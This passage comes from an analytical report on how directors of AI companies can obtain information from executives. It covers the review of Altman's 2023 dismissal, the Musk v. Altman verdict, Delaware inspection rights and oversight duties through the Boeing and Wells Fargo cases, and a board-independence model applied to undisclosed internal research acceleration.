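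WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, and OpenAI's statements to its investors, customers or business partners.

WilmerHale judged that the announcement of 17 November, which charged that Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That means the board gave its real reasons, but it does not establish that they were correct. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct can be bad enough to permit a dismissal without requiring one, but Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him.

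OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, though many employees and executives had expected a full written report. The summary does not discuss individual episodes, so readers cannot tell whether WilmerHale checked the DSB's records on GPT-4 Turbo or asked Kwon what he had told Altman. The public knows about the most thorough check anyone made only through the account of a board that Altman was about to rejoin. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

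Toner and McCauley did not accept that the matter was closed. In a joint statement printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Witnesses gave much of this evidence under oath at the 2026 trial, but the court did not rule on it. Musk argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a profit-making business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that he had filed both claims after the statute of limitations had expired. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided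 otherwise, but she accepted its finding immediately.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Their answers mean they thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued in 2024. That points to events no later than 2021, but the disputes over what Altman told the directors date almost entirely from 2022 and 2023.

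A verdict on the substance might not have settled those disputes either. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the board's complaints of 2023 as further evidence that the executives were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. The jurors could have believed all of Toner's testimony and still found that no charitable trust existed, or found that Altman had breached one without deciding whether he misled his board. Altman conceded on the stand that there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", but KTVU reports that he also testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board".

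Musk announced an appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested it would be difficult, because when the deadline expired is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence on it. The trial covered only three of his dozens of claims, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026), and the others were still pending after the verdict. If he wins the appeal, a court may have to decide what OpenAI owed a donor, but it could do so without deciding what Altman owed his directors.

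## A director's legal right to inspect company records

OpenAI's directors could have asked for the Deployment Safety Board's files in 2023, and the executives could have refused. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. A Delaware director whose request is refused can go to the state's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury. The judges usually side with the director, but they can only order a company to hand over records that exist.

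Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. This authority belongs to the directors as a group. A majority can order the chief executive to produce a document or run a test, but one director cannot.

A director acting alone has to use Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, which lets any director examine the company's records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company refuses, the director can sue, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection.

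### "Virtually unfettered" access

Delaware judges often call a director's access to company records "virtually unfettered". Bouchard (2019), in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc*, applied the phrase to John Schnatter, whose fellow directors wanted him off the board. Schnatter had founded the pizza chain Papa John's and owned about 30% of it. In July 2018 Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur on a training call. He resigned as chairman at the board's request but refused to resign as a director. The other directors formed a committee, which decided within three hours to end two of his agreements with the company. Schnatter demanded seventeen categories of documents to find out whether the directors had acted properly, and the company rejected most of the demand.

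To inspect company records, a director has to show only that he is a director, that he asked for the records and that the company refused. The company then has to prove that his purpose is more likely than not improper. Papa John's argued that Schnatter really wanted to clear his name. Bouchard, then the court's chief judge, accepted that the documents might matter to Schnatter personally, but believed that he also wanted to investigate the other directors, which is a proper purpose.

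The company also argued that Schnatter needed "ample evidence" of mismanagement before he could inspect its records. Bouchard rejected this, so a director can do so on suspicion alone. This matters to a director worried about an unreleased model, because the evidence is likely to be in files she has not seen.

Schnatter won access to emails and text messages of the other directors, the chief executive and the general counsel, including those on personal phones. He could also see the legal advice that the other directors had seen. Schnatter had asked for every message that mentioned him, but Bouchard limited him to those about changing his relationship with the company.

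The right also prevents a company from informing some directors and not others. Bouchard (2018) repeated this rule in *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, writing that a company "cannot pick and choose which directors will receive which information". Shari Redstone controlled about 80% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS and wanted it to merge with Viacom. She and two allies sat on its board of fourteen, and her side asked to see what the company's lawyers had told the other directors. Bouchard ordered CBS to produce the lawyers' advice from the time the first special committee considering the merger began work in 2016, except for anything the lawyers had done to help the committees.

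### Limits on the right

Bouchard followed Laster (2013), who described in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* three situations in which a company may withhold legal advice from a director. In the first, the director agreed in advance to a restriction. In the second, the board openly set up a special committee without the director. In the third, the director and the company have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer expect the board's lawyers to represent him too.

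Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm was its largest stockholder. In March 2013 the firm announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors began preparing a large financial deal without telling him, and the company's lawyer assured him that no transaction was under consideration. On Friday 29 March he received about 460 pages of documents and learned that the board would vote on the deal the next day. The company had given him access to the information but little time to absorb it, which Sharpe calls an assimilation problem. The board approved the deal over his objection.

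Relations had probably been worsening since Kalisman's firm announced its candidates, but Laster treated the two sides as opponents only from 30 March because the other directors had hidden what they were doing until then. A board therefore cannot secretly decide that a director is an opponent and use that decision to justify withholding advice.

The law is less clear on how much of this right directors can give up by agreement. Laster left the question open because nobody claimed that Kalisman had signed such an agreement. An AI company could well ask new directors to accept restrictions on access to its most sensitive research, and a court might have to decide whether they could still do their job.

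These three limits concern legal advice and other privileged material, so they don't clearly allow a company to withhold a model's test results from a director. Sending the results through the company's lawyers would not help the company much either, because a director can normally see privileged documents.

A director's inspection right is also limited to company records. George Chammas and Laurent Delifer were founders and directors of NavLink, a Lebanon-based information-technology company. In *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc.*, they complained that the chairman had received draft minutes months before they did, according to VanHofwegen. They also suspected that other directors were meeting without them, and asked for private messages among the directors and managers.

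In 2016, the court refused to order disclosure of the messages on suspicion alone. Bouchard later summarised the test as requiring a director to have a proper purpose and identify specific records, and the messages to affect the company's "rights, duties, and obligations". An email in which two directors plan to remove a third from her post would probably meet this test, but gossip between them would not.

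A director can also lose the right by having an improper purpose, though this is rare. The usual example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Louis E. Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services, Inc* (2016). Louis Bizzari had founded the waste company but fallen out with its two other principals, and the judge found that he was willing to compete with it. The law firm Morris James called the decision "almost unprecedented" in *Court of Chancery Denies Director Full Inspection Rights*. A company cannot refuse merely because a director might leak what she reads, since it can sue her if she does. But a director who had invested in a rival AI company might have her inspection rights limited, as Bizzari's were.

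### The 2025 amendment

Delaware rewrote Section 220 in March 2025, mainly to restrict stockholders' inspection rights. Stockholders could previously ask for "books and records", a term the statute didn't define, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The new text defines it as a list of mostly formal documents, such as bylaws, minutes and annual accounts. The changes apply to demands made after 17 February 2025.

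The list includes materials that the board received in connection with its decisions. A stockholder therefore mostly sees what the directors saw, so an inspection is a poor way to discover what executives have kept from the board. A stockholder who wants other specific records has to show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are essential.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) adds "other corporate records" to what a director may examine. Without this addition, the new definition of "books and records" could have restricted directors by accident, because it applies to all of Section 220 and the director's right used the same term. The new restrictions on what a court may order apply only to stockholders' cases, and the company must still prove that a director's purpose is improper.

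*When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) noted that directors already had broader access than stockholders. The amendment has widened that gap. A director could argue that the phrase "other corporate records" covers more than the old wording and weakens the NavLink test. This argument seems unconvincing, because the act's official summary explains the stockholder changes in detail and mentions no change for directors.

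### A demand about internal acceleration

In a hypothetical case set in June 2026, an outside director of a Delaware AI company hears from a departing researcher that an unreleased model has doubled the speed of the company's research. The board papers have mentioned only "strong gains on research tasks". She asks the chief executive, who replies that the results are preliminary. She could accept that answer, since the law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Instead, on 1 July she sends a written demand for evaluation results, compute records, staff messages and access to the model. Her stated purpose is to find out whether the model is speeding up research and whether the board knows enough to oversee its use.

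A dispute over dental practices in Florida is a good guide to what would happen next. Jose Mellado was a director of a holding company whose subsidiary managed practices that he and his wife had founded. After the subsidiary dismissed him as its chief executive, the directors from a private equity firm formed a committee and planned a share issue without him. He demanded thirteen categories of records. In *Jose Mellado, D.M.D. v. ACPDO Parent Inc*, the magistrate, David (2023), recommended that he get the formal papers but refused his broad requests for emails. A judge of the court could review the magistrate's recommendations.

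The director at the AI company would probably get the evaluation results, because written reports on what an unreleased model can do plainly concern the company's business. But she would have to identify the reports without knowing what the tests are called. The company would likely refuse a request for "everything about the new model", but she could ask for all reports since January that compare its performance on research tasks with that of earlier models or staff.

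She might also argue that she should see the reports because the chief executive sits on the board and has seen them, but she would do better to rely on her own need for them. In Mellado's case, the other directors were also officers, and David found no clear distinction between what they received as directors and what they received as officers. Mellado got the papers from monthly operations meetings because the others attended those meetings as directors. A chief executive who reads a test result at his desk is probably reading it as an executive.

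Compute records show how many chips each team or project uses. They resemble the financial records that Mellado's company offered him before the trial, and a court would probably order a company to produce at least the monthly summaries. The records could show that AI agents now use a third of the chips used for research. That would be useful for a director to know, but it would not prove that research had become faster.

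The director's request for staff messages would probably fail if it covered every message about research speed. David refused Mellado nearly two years of messages about "business and operations", partly because he had not pointed to specific records. The director's best argument is that AI researchers often conduct company business in chat channels. David cites *Bruckel v. TAUC Holdings* (2023), in which the court held that if managers run a company informally, the informal documents are its records. If the evaluation team posts its results only in one channel, she should ask for a few months of messages from that channel.

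A request for access to the model is the least likely to succeed. A director may examine and copy records, but although a model is stored as a file, the file is useless to her unless the company runs it. A court would probably see running the model as an experiment rather than an inspection. A majority of the board could order the company to run it under Section 141(a). The chief executive could also agree to run it, and a director should ask him before assuming he won't.

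A ruling would probably come four to six months after the director's demand. Schnatter got his just under six months after his demand, and Mellado got his after exactly four. In both cases the company refused within a week, and the lawsuit took the rest of the time. The director would have an answer between early November and the end of December. If the researcher was right about the doubling, the company would by then have done as much further research as it used to do in eight to twelve months.

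Courts can move faster when somebody is about to make a decision that is hard to reverse. Mellado had sued separately over the share issuance in June 2023 and received some documents about it 23 days later, after the court had briefly paused the deadline for minority stockholders to decide whether to invest. Laster ruled two days after Kalisman filed his motion, while the hotel company's deal was still incomplete. Internal acceleration has no closing date, so the director would find it harder to explain why the court should hurry.

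The company would probably also attack her motives. Mellado had offered evidence to a Florida agency that was investigating the practices for Medicaid fraud, and David found that one of his purposes in seeking records was to help the agency. Mellado kept his right because his main purpose was to do his job as a director, but his other purposes counted against his requests for messages. He also refused to answer questions about the agency, so David made him prove that his purpose was proper. A director who has been talking to an AI regulator should expect questions about it and should answer them unless she has a good legal reason not to.

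Even a director who wins access to every record requested would still have large gaps in their information. If nobody has compared the pace of research with and without the model, Section 220(d) does not oblige the company to do so. The head of research may believe that the pace has doubled but never have written it down. The right also does not let a director question staff. During his lawsuit, Mellado could question one company representative for two hours on three topics, but not the two other directors personally. Executives who expect an inspection may also write less down, though a research organisation that stopped recording its results would soon struggle to continue its work.

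The director could take whatever she obtained to the next board meeting. Bouchard held that Schnatter could use his documents inside the company to argue his case, but not to sue on the company's behalf without its consent. The director would have to keep the records confidential, and she would still need to persuade a majority of the board to change how the company uses the model. She would have the right to inspect records only while she remained a director, and at OpenAI Group, for example, the Foundation can replace any director at any time.

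### Nonprofit parents, trusts and advisory councils

A director of a nonprofit parent such as the OpenAI Foundation may find the right less useful, because the subsidiary holds most of the records. Delaware extends the inspection right to directors of nonprofits that have no stock, but Section 220(d) covers only "the corporation's" records. The part of Section 220 on stockholders does cover the records of a subsidiary that the parent controls, but a nonprofit without stock has no stockholders who could invoke that part.

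Mellado's case helps a little, because he was a director of the parent and David recommended that he see financial records and meeting papers from its subsidiaries. But other directors of the parent were already attending those meetings. If nobody on the Foundation's board had received OpenAI Group's test results, a director would have to make the harder, though still reasonable, argument that the Foundation controls the records because it controls the company.

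Section 220(d) gave most of the Foundation's directors a right to inspect the Group's records, because under the arrangement of October 2025 they also sat on the Group's board. Zico Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee, was only an observer on that board, and observers have no such right. He would have to rely on the committee's contractual rights or ask a colleague who sat on both boards.

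The Foundation is also a stockholder of the Group, but the 2025 amendment limits the records it can demand as one. It might get more through the directors it appoints. Laster wrote that when everyone understands a director to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder can generally see what the director sees. Bouchard applied similar reasoning in the CBS case, where he refused to bar Redstone from sharing the legal advice with her holding company. He wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect her to separate what she knew in one role from what she knew in the other. But although the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors, it is doubtful that each of them serves as its representative.

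Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that elects directors of the company. Trustees who are not directors themselves do not have a director's right to inspect company records. The trust holds a special class of shares, so it could probably demand records as a stockholder, but it would mostly get what the board had already seen. The directors it elects have the full right to inspect records, but may not be free to share what they find with the trustees. Members of an advisory council have neither shares nor board seats, so they can see only what the company has agreed to show them.

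Section 6334 of California's Corporations Code gives directors of charitable nonprofits an "absolute right" to inspect and copy records of every kind at any reasonable time, and to inspect the organisation's physical property. Directors do not need to state a purpose. Courts have still limited this right. In *Chantiles v. Lake Forest II* (1995), which concerned the same wording in the law for another type of nonprofit, a California appeals court refused to give a homeowners' association director unrestricted access to members' ballots.

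The OpenAI Foundation works in California but is a Delaware corporation, and courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a corporation and its directors. California's inspection law for directors of business corporations explicitly covers subsidiaries and out-of-state companies with their main office in California, but Delaware's courts are unlikely to accept it. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to let a stockholder use California's inspection law against a Delaware company, and it would probably treat a director the same way.

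## The duty of executives to report and of boards to ask

The right to inspect records mainly helps a director who already suspects something. Delaware law also requires executives to tell the board certain things without being asked, and requires directors to set up some way for that information to reach them.

### Three duties

An officer's duty of candour comes from agency law, the rules for anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, has argued that these rules also apply inside companies, so executives owe the board the same frankness that any agent owes a client. Travis Laster, the judge in the Kalisman case, relied on this principle in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Officers must disclose facts they know if they should realise that those facts may affect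 the board's decisions. Stevelman and Haan (2020), in *Boards in Information Governance*, write that the duty applies at all times and bears on what officers report to their superiors.

The duty of candour covers ordinary business facts as well as misconduct. Suppose the board of the invented AI company is about to vote on next year's budget for safety testing, and the head of research knows that the new model solved six out of ten research problems. He should tell the directors, even though nobody has done anything wrong. A sincere belief that the result was unimportant, which was roughly Altman's defence about ChatGPT, would not fully excuse his silence, because the test includes what an officer should have known.

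An officer's duty to report warning signs is narrower. Stockholders of McDonald's sued its former global head of human resources, alleging that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop, harassed employees himself and not told the directors about the problem. Employees had filed two coordinated rounds of complaints with the federal employment regulator. A walkout in 30 cities followed the first round, and a strike in ten cities followed the second.

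Laster refused to dismiss the case in January 2023, holding that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. Many lawyers had long believed this, according to O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023), but no Delaware court had definitively held it. An officer must try to set up a system that brings him timely information, and must deal with warning signs in his own area or report them upward. He also cannot ignore credible evidence that another part of the company is breaking the law.

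Laster defined a warning sign broadly enough to include anything the board would want to know, which would cover the six out of ten. But to win, a stockholder has to show that the officer knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously did nothing, and a good test result is not evidence of misconduct.

The directors' own oversight duty is older, and Morgan Zurn recounts its history in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case in which William Allen, then the court's chief judge, called claims that directors had breached it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously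 failed to monitor it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. An ice-cream company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule about what managers had to report. The Delaware Supreme Court let the stockholders' case go ahead because the directors had left the company's most important safety matter to management's discretion. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes a revival of oversight liability in Delaware after a dormant period.

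If the head of research says nothing about the six-out-of-ten result, he has probably breached his duty of candour but not his duty to report warning signs. The directors have not breached their duties if they made a real attempt to learn about such results.

### The protection for directors who rely on officers

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or advice from experts. *Beyond the Board of Directors* (Alces, 2011) points out that the officers often choose those experts. In the McDonald's case, Laster explained that directors could still rely on an officer who was overseeing his area badly if they had no reason to know he was doing so.

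Some protection of this kind is necessary. Part-time directors cannot recheck every figure, and few people would join a board if an executive's lie could bankrupt them.

But Section 141(e) also makes it fairly safe for directors not to ask questions. A director who reads "strong gains on research tasks" without asking what the phrase means has relied on an officer's report. If she asks and learns the specific results, she may have to act on them. If she then handles the matter badly, a plaintiff can use her knowledge against her, which leaves her in a worse legal position than if she had never asked.

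The oversight duty limits this incentive, because directors who have set up no reporting system have little to rely on. Zurn wrote that an effective system is what allows directors to assume that all is well when they receive no warning. A director who cared only about her own liability would therefore want a reporting system that includes quarterly meetings but rarely uncovers problems.

Alces concludes that large public companies should eventually do without boards, and in the meantime should fill their boards with representatives of lenders and shareholders. Such directors would have money at stake and might well ask harder questions. They would also have less reason to object to faster research, because it would probably make their investments more valuable.

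### Boeing's board did not ask

Stockholders who sued Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes alleged that the board had no regular way of hearing about aircraft safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery had to accept their well-supported allegations at the pleading stage, and the case settled before a trial could test them. The stockholders did have about 630,000 pages of company records to draw on.

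In August 2011, Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an existing plane with new, larger engines. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The engines tended to tilt the plane upward, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was prone to false readings.

None of the five standing committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it in 2019. Engineers' concerns went to an internal Safety Review Board that had no link to the directors. John Briggs, who retired from the board in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

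On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. In a half-page email, he said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. He also did not tell them about the Federal Aviation Administration's estimate that, without a fix, the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, or that Boeing's own analysis was consistent with this.

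The Wall Street Journal reported on MCAS on 12 November. Muilenburg told the directors the article was "categorically false", and they accepted this. They held their first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. On 25 February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation. Thirteen days later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

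Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the directors could be sued both for failing to set up a reporting system and for ignoring the first crash. She also found evidence in their emails that they knew what they should have been doing. Arthur Collins, one of the first directors to press for change, had proposed in an email that the board give a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, where he had also been a director, began with product safety. His email helped the case against the entire board. The lawsuit settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

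Directors of an AI company would need an internal system to learn that its research had sped up, whereas Boeing's directors, as Zurn remarked, did not need one to learn that a plane had crashed.

### Wells Fargo's board asked

Wells Fargo's directors asked for a figure and received one much smaller than the one they had asked for. Employees of the bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, had opened accounts without customers' permission, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned and approved, traces what information reached the board.

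The Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in December 2013. Management put them on the board's list of noteworthy risks two months later and lowered their rating from high to medium in February 2015. In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank. The board's Risk Committee arranged a presentation and expressly asked how many people the Community Bank had dismissed for such violations.

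A draft of the presentation gave a figure of about 1% of employees in the regional bank. Somebody deleted the figure during a conference call, and none of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. Judging by the emails, the most likely reason is that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, argued that the figure was unreliable. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, backed her.

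On 19 May the Risk Committee heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs. The bank's internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, so the committee's figure was about 9% of the total. The 230 came from a single investigation of two kinds of abuse. For one of them, falsifying customers' phone numbers, the Community Bank had looked only at employees with at least 50 violations in three months.

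Several directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California. They still believed roughly the same in February 2016, when the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk.

The audit committee received accurate figures in May 2016, which showed that 1,327 people had lost their jobs in 2014, slightly more than the earlier count, and 960 in 2015. According to the directors, the board first learned from settlements that September that about 5,300 people had lost their jobs since 2011. The board may not have known the total before then, but the figures its audit committee received in May accounted for more than 40% of it.

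Sharpe would call the 230 figure an accuracy problem. For years, the board had also had trouble assimilating the information it received. Audit committee papers had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, and in the years before the scandal it appeared in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud.

The directors were investigating themselves, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. They admitted some failings, such as not insisting on concrete plans from management. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that their report had failed in all three of its aims of finding the causes, preventing a repetition and restoring trust. Majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee later found that the board had repeatedly let management submit deficient plans. The story of the deleted figure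 is more reliable than the rest because it is based on emails as well as the directors' memories.

A board that asks how much AI has sped up its company's research could be misled by an accurate answer. The executives might give it a figure for the one team that happened to measure its own speed.

### Would the threat of liability keep an AI board informed?

The risk of personal liability will lead directors of an AI company to make sure they hear about internal acceleration only if four conditions hold. Acceleration has to be central to the company's mission or risks, a failure to monitor it has to count as bad faith, somebody has to be able to sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit has to change what directors do.

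Acceleration is central in the ordinary sense. OpenAI publicly made automating research a goal, and Anthropic discussed its acceleration threshold in the filing for its share sale. The legal sense is narrower. Zurn stressed that aircraft safety was essential to Boeing's business and that outside regulators oversaw it, as they do food safety. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* mentions two later cases that also involved legal requirements, one about a drug company that did not comply with regulations and one about a car-parts company that did not properly monitor its financial reporting. Few laws so far require a company to measure how fast its research is going, though new AI statutes could change that.

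Under Delaware law, directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, however profitable that would be, but they may take large business risks and lose. In 2009 the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on subprime mortgages. Using models to speed up research looks much more like taking a business risk than breaking the law. Laster's McDonald's opinion slightly supports the opposing view that the duty of oversight extends to such use, because he wrote that reporting systems should cover business performance as well as compliance with the law.

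A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the acceleration had led the company to break a law. For example, a company might tell investors that it had not reached its own threshold when its researchers knew that it had. The directors would then have failed to discover that the company was misleading investors, which is illegal.

Bad faith is harder to prove. The invented company has a safety committee that meets every quarter and reviews model releases. Nobody requires management to report on research speed, the six out of ten never reached the directors, and they heard only good news. Much of this resembles the Boeing case. But Zurn wrote that the failings she listed there were not a set of requirements, and that directors must make a good-faith effort. A committee that overlooked research speed has still made some effort to oversee safety.

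Laster took a similar view when he ruled on the claims against McDonald's directors in March 2023. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023) explains that the stockholders' criticisms of how the directors responded to warnings did not show bad faith. But directors of AI companies have less excuse than they had a few years ago. Since OpenAI and METR published their findings in autumn 2026, a director of a leading company would find it difficult to claim that she had never thought of the subject.

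The right to sue belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can take over only if they show that the board cannot judge the matter fairly. Boeing's stockholders met this test for their claim against the directors by arguing that nine of the twelve were at risk of liability. They lost their claim against the officers because they had not shown why the board could not bring it. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the McDonald's case failed partly for the same reason, five weeks after Laster recognised the officers' duty.

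For a suit to succeed, the company must also have suffered a loss. Boeing estimated that the crashes cost it more than $22 billion. Internal acceleration might make an AI company richer for years, and outsiders harmed by the acceleration could not sue over a duty that directors owe to the company. Stockholders would also have a harder time collecting evidence than Boeing's did, because Delaware narrowed their right to inspect company records in 2025.

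The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no stockholders who could sue its directors. A state attorney general normally can, but would first have to hear about the problem. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose stockholders can bring the same kind of claim as Boeing's stockholders. To enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's mission, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares under Delaware law. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. In an unlisted company valued at $500 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion. The Foundation met this requirement with its 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, but most of its directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board and would have been defendants in the suit.

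Even a strong claim may not worry directors much. Zurn ruled almost three years after the first crash, and the settlement was about 1% of Boeing's estimated costs. Insurers often pay such settlements.

The threat also falls mainly on directors, although executives have the information. Wells Fargo's board could punish its executives without proving bad faith in court. It dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank for cause and cancelled, reduced or took back more than $180 million in pay across the bank's leadership. Tolstedt alone lost about $66 million. An executive deciding whether to report an awkward result probably has more to fear from dismissal and lost pay than from a *Caremark* claim.

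### Whether the cases changed what boards do

Defenders of the oversight duty can reply that it influences boards mainly outside court, through lawyers' advice. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) placed the ruling in a series of oversight cases about product safety and drew practical lessons for directors. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advised boards to review their committees' charters and how information reaches them. Stevelman and Haan had already written in 2020 that *Caremark* duties were reshaping how boards govern information systems.

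This is good evidence that lawyers changed their advice, but weaker evidence that directors learned more as a result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) particularly emphasized documenting oversight in a form the company can show stockholders. A board could follow that advice by recording in its minutes that it discussed internal acceleration for ten minutes, even if no one understood the discussion.

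Boeing's board set up a committee on aircraft design and safety processes in April 2019 and a permanent safety committee in August. By late October the company had a system for sending safety reports to the board. Muilenburg began to receive weekly reports of problems engineers had raised. He later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes soon after the first crash.

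But the board began these reforms less than a month after the second crash, seven months before stockholders filed the first of the complaints behind Zurn's ruling. The directors may already have expected a lawsuit, but the deaths and the FAA's grounding of the fleet probably mattered more. Some directors also seem to have had limited enthusiasm for the work. More than half of the first committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions had only one director present.

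A more convincing defence of the oversight duty is that it pushes boards to ask direct questions, which make it riskier for executives to keep quiet. Tolstedt could leave the number of dismissals out of a presentation and say she had thought it unimportant, until the Risk Committee asked for it. After that, leaving it out meant withholding information the directors had requested. An AI company's board could put its executives in the same position by asking in writing for every test that compares a model with the company's own researchers. The board might still have to wait, as Wells Fargo's directors did for a year before they received accurate figures.

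## Why executives withhold information, and what a board can infer from silence

A chief executive who tells the board that AI is speeding up the company's research gets the directors' advice, but also gives them a reason to interfere. If he expects a lot of interference and little useful advice, he may say nothing. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a tougher board can end up knowing less, so shareholders may do better with directors who are friendlier to the chief executive.

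### A tougher board may hear less

The company in the model has to choose one of many possible projects. The chief executive knows which group of projects is realistic. The directors have the experience to pick the best project in that group, but they have time to study only one group. Sometimes they find the right group by themselves. If they don't, they have nothing useful to contribute unless the chief executive tells them which group it is. He can tell them the truth or stay silent.

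The directors then decide how hard to push for control of the decision. If they get it, they choose the project that is best for shareholders; otherwise, they advise the chief executive and he chooses. He prefers a somewhat different project than shareholders do, and he also dislikes losing control for its own sake. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower's remark that formally overruling a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO".

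In this model, independent directors are those who find it easier to oppose the chief executive. Any director who knows more will push harder for control, because they can do more with it. Sharing information therefore gets the chief executive better advice but makes him more likely to lose control. That added risk grows with the board's independence, while the quality of the advice does not, so he tells the board everything if its independence is below a cutoff and nothing if it is above.

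Suppose that board independence and the range of good projects both run from 0 to 1, and that the chief executive's favourite project is 0.05 away from the shareholders'. A fully independent board takes control 0.25% of the time if the chief executive withholds information and 1.8% of the time, about seven times as often, if he shares it.

The cutoff is (V − v) / (v × (b − v)), where V is the average squared error he expects when he picks a project without useful advice (0.083 here), v is the error with advice (0.016), and b is the value he puts on control. If b is 8.5, the cutoff is about 0.5, so he talks freely to a half-independent board but tells a fully independent one nothing. When only he has the information, shareholders lose almost five times as much under the fully independent board.

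In this example he values control about a hundred times as much as the error at stake, which seems extreme. He has to value it that much to stay silent only because, in the model, directors lose a lot by pushing for control. If the board intervened more readily, he would stay silent even if he valued control less.

How independent a board shareholders should choose depends on how much the executive cares about control. If he cares little, they can appoint a fully independent board and he will still share information with it. If he cares more, they should choose a board just friendly enough to keep him sharing. If he cares a great deal, a board that friendly would hardly oversee him, so shareholders may do better with a fully independent board that gets no help from him, provided its directors discover enough by themselves.

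The cutoff falls to zero if the directors' advice is worthless to the chief executive. This is a concern at an AI company because former bankers can advise on a share sale but probably can't help a head of research choose experiments. A chief executive who expects only interference from telling directors about a research result might withhold it even from a fairly friendly board.

A friendly board is also a poor remedy when the risk falls on people outside the company. Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, who benefit from a well-advised chief executive even if the board rarely overrules him. The public benefits much less when executives tell directors about acceleration because the directors are unlikely to act on it.

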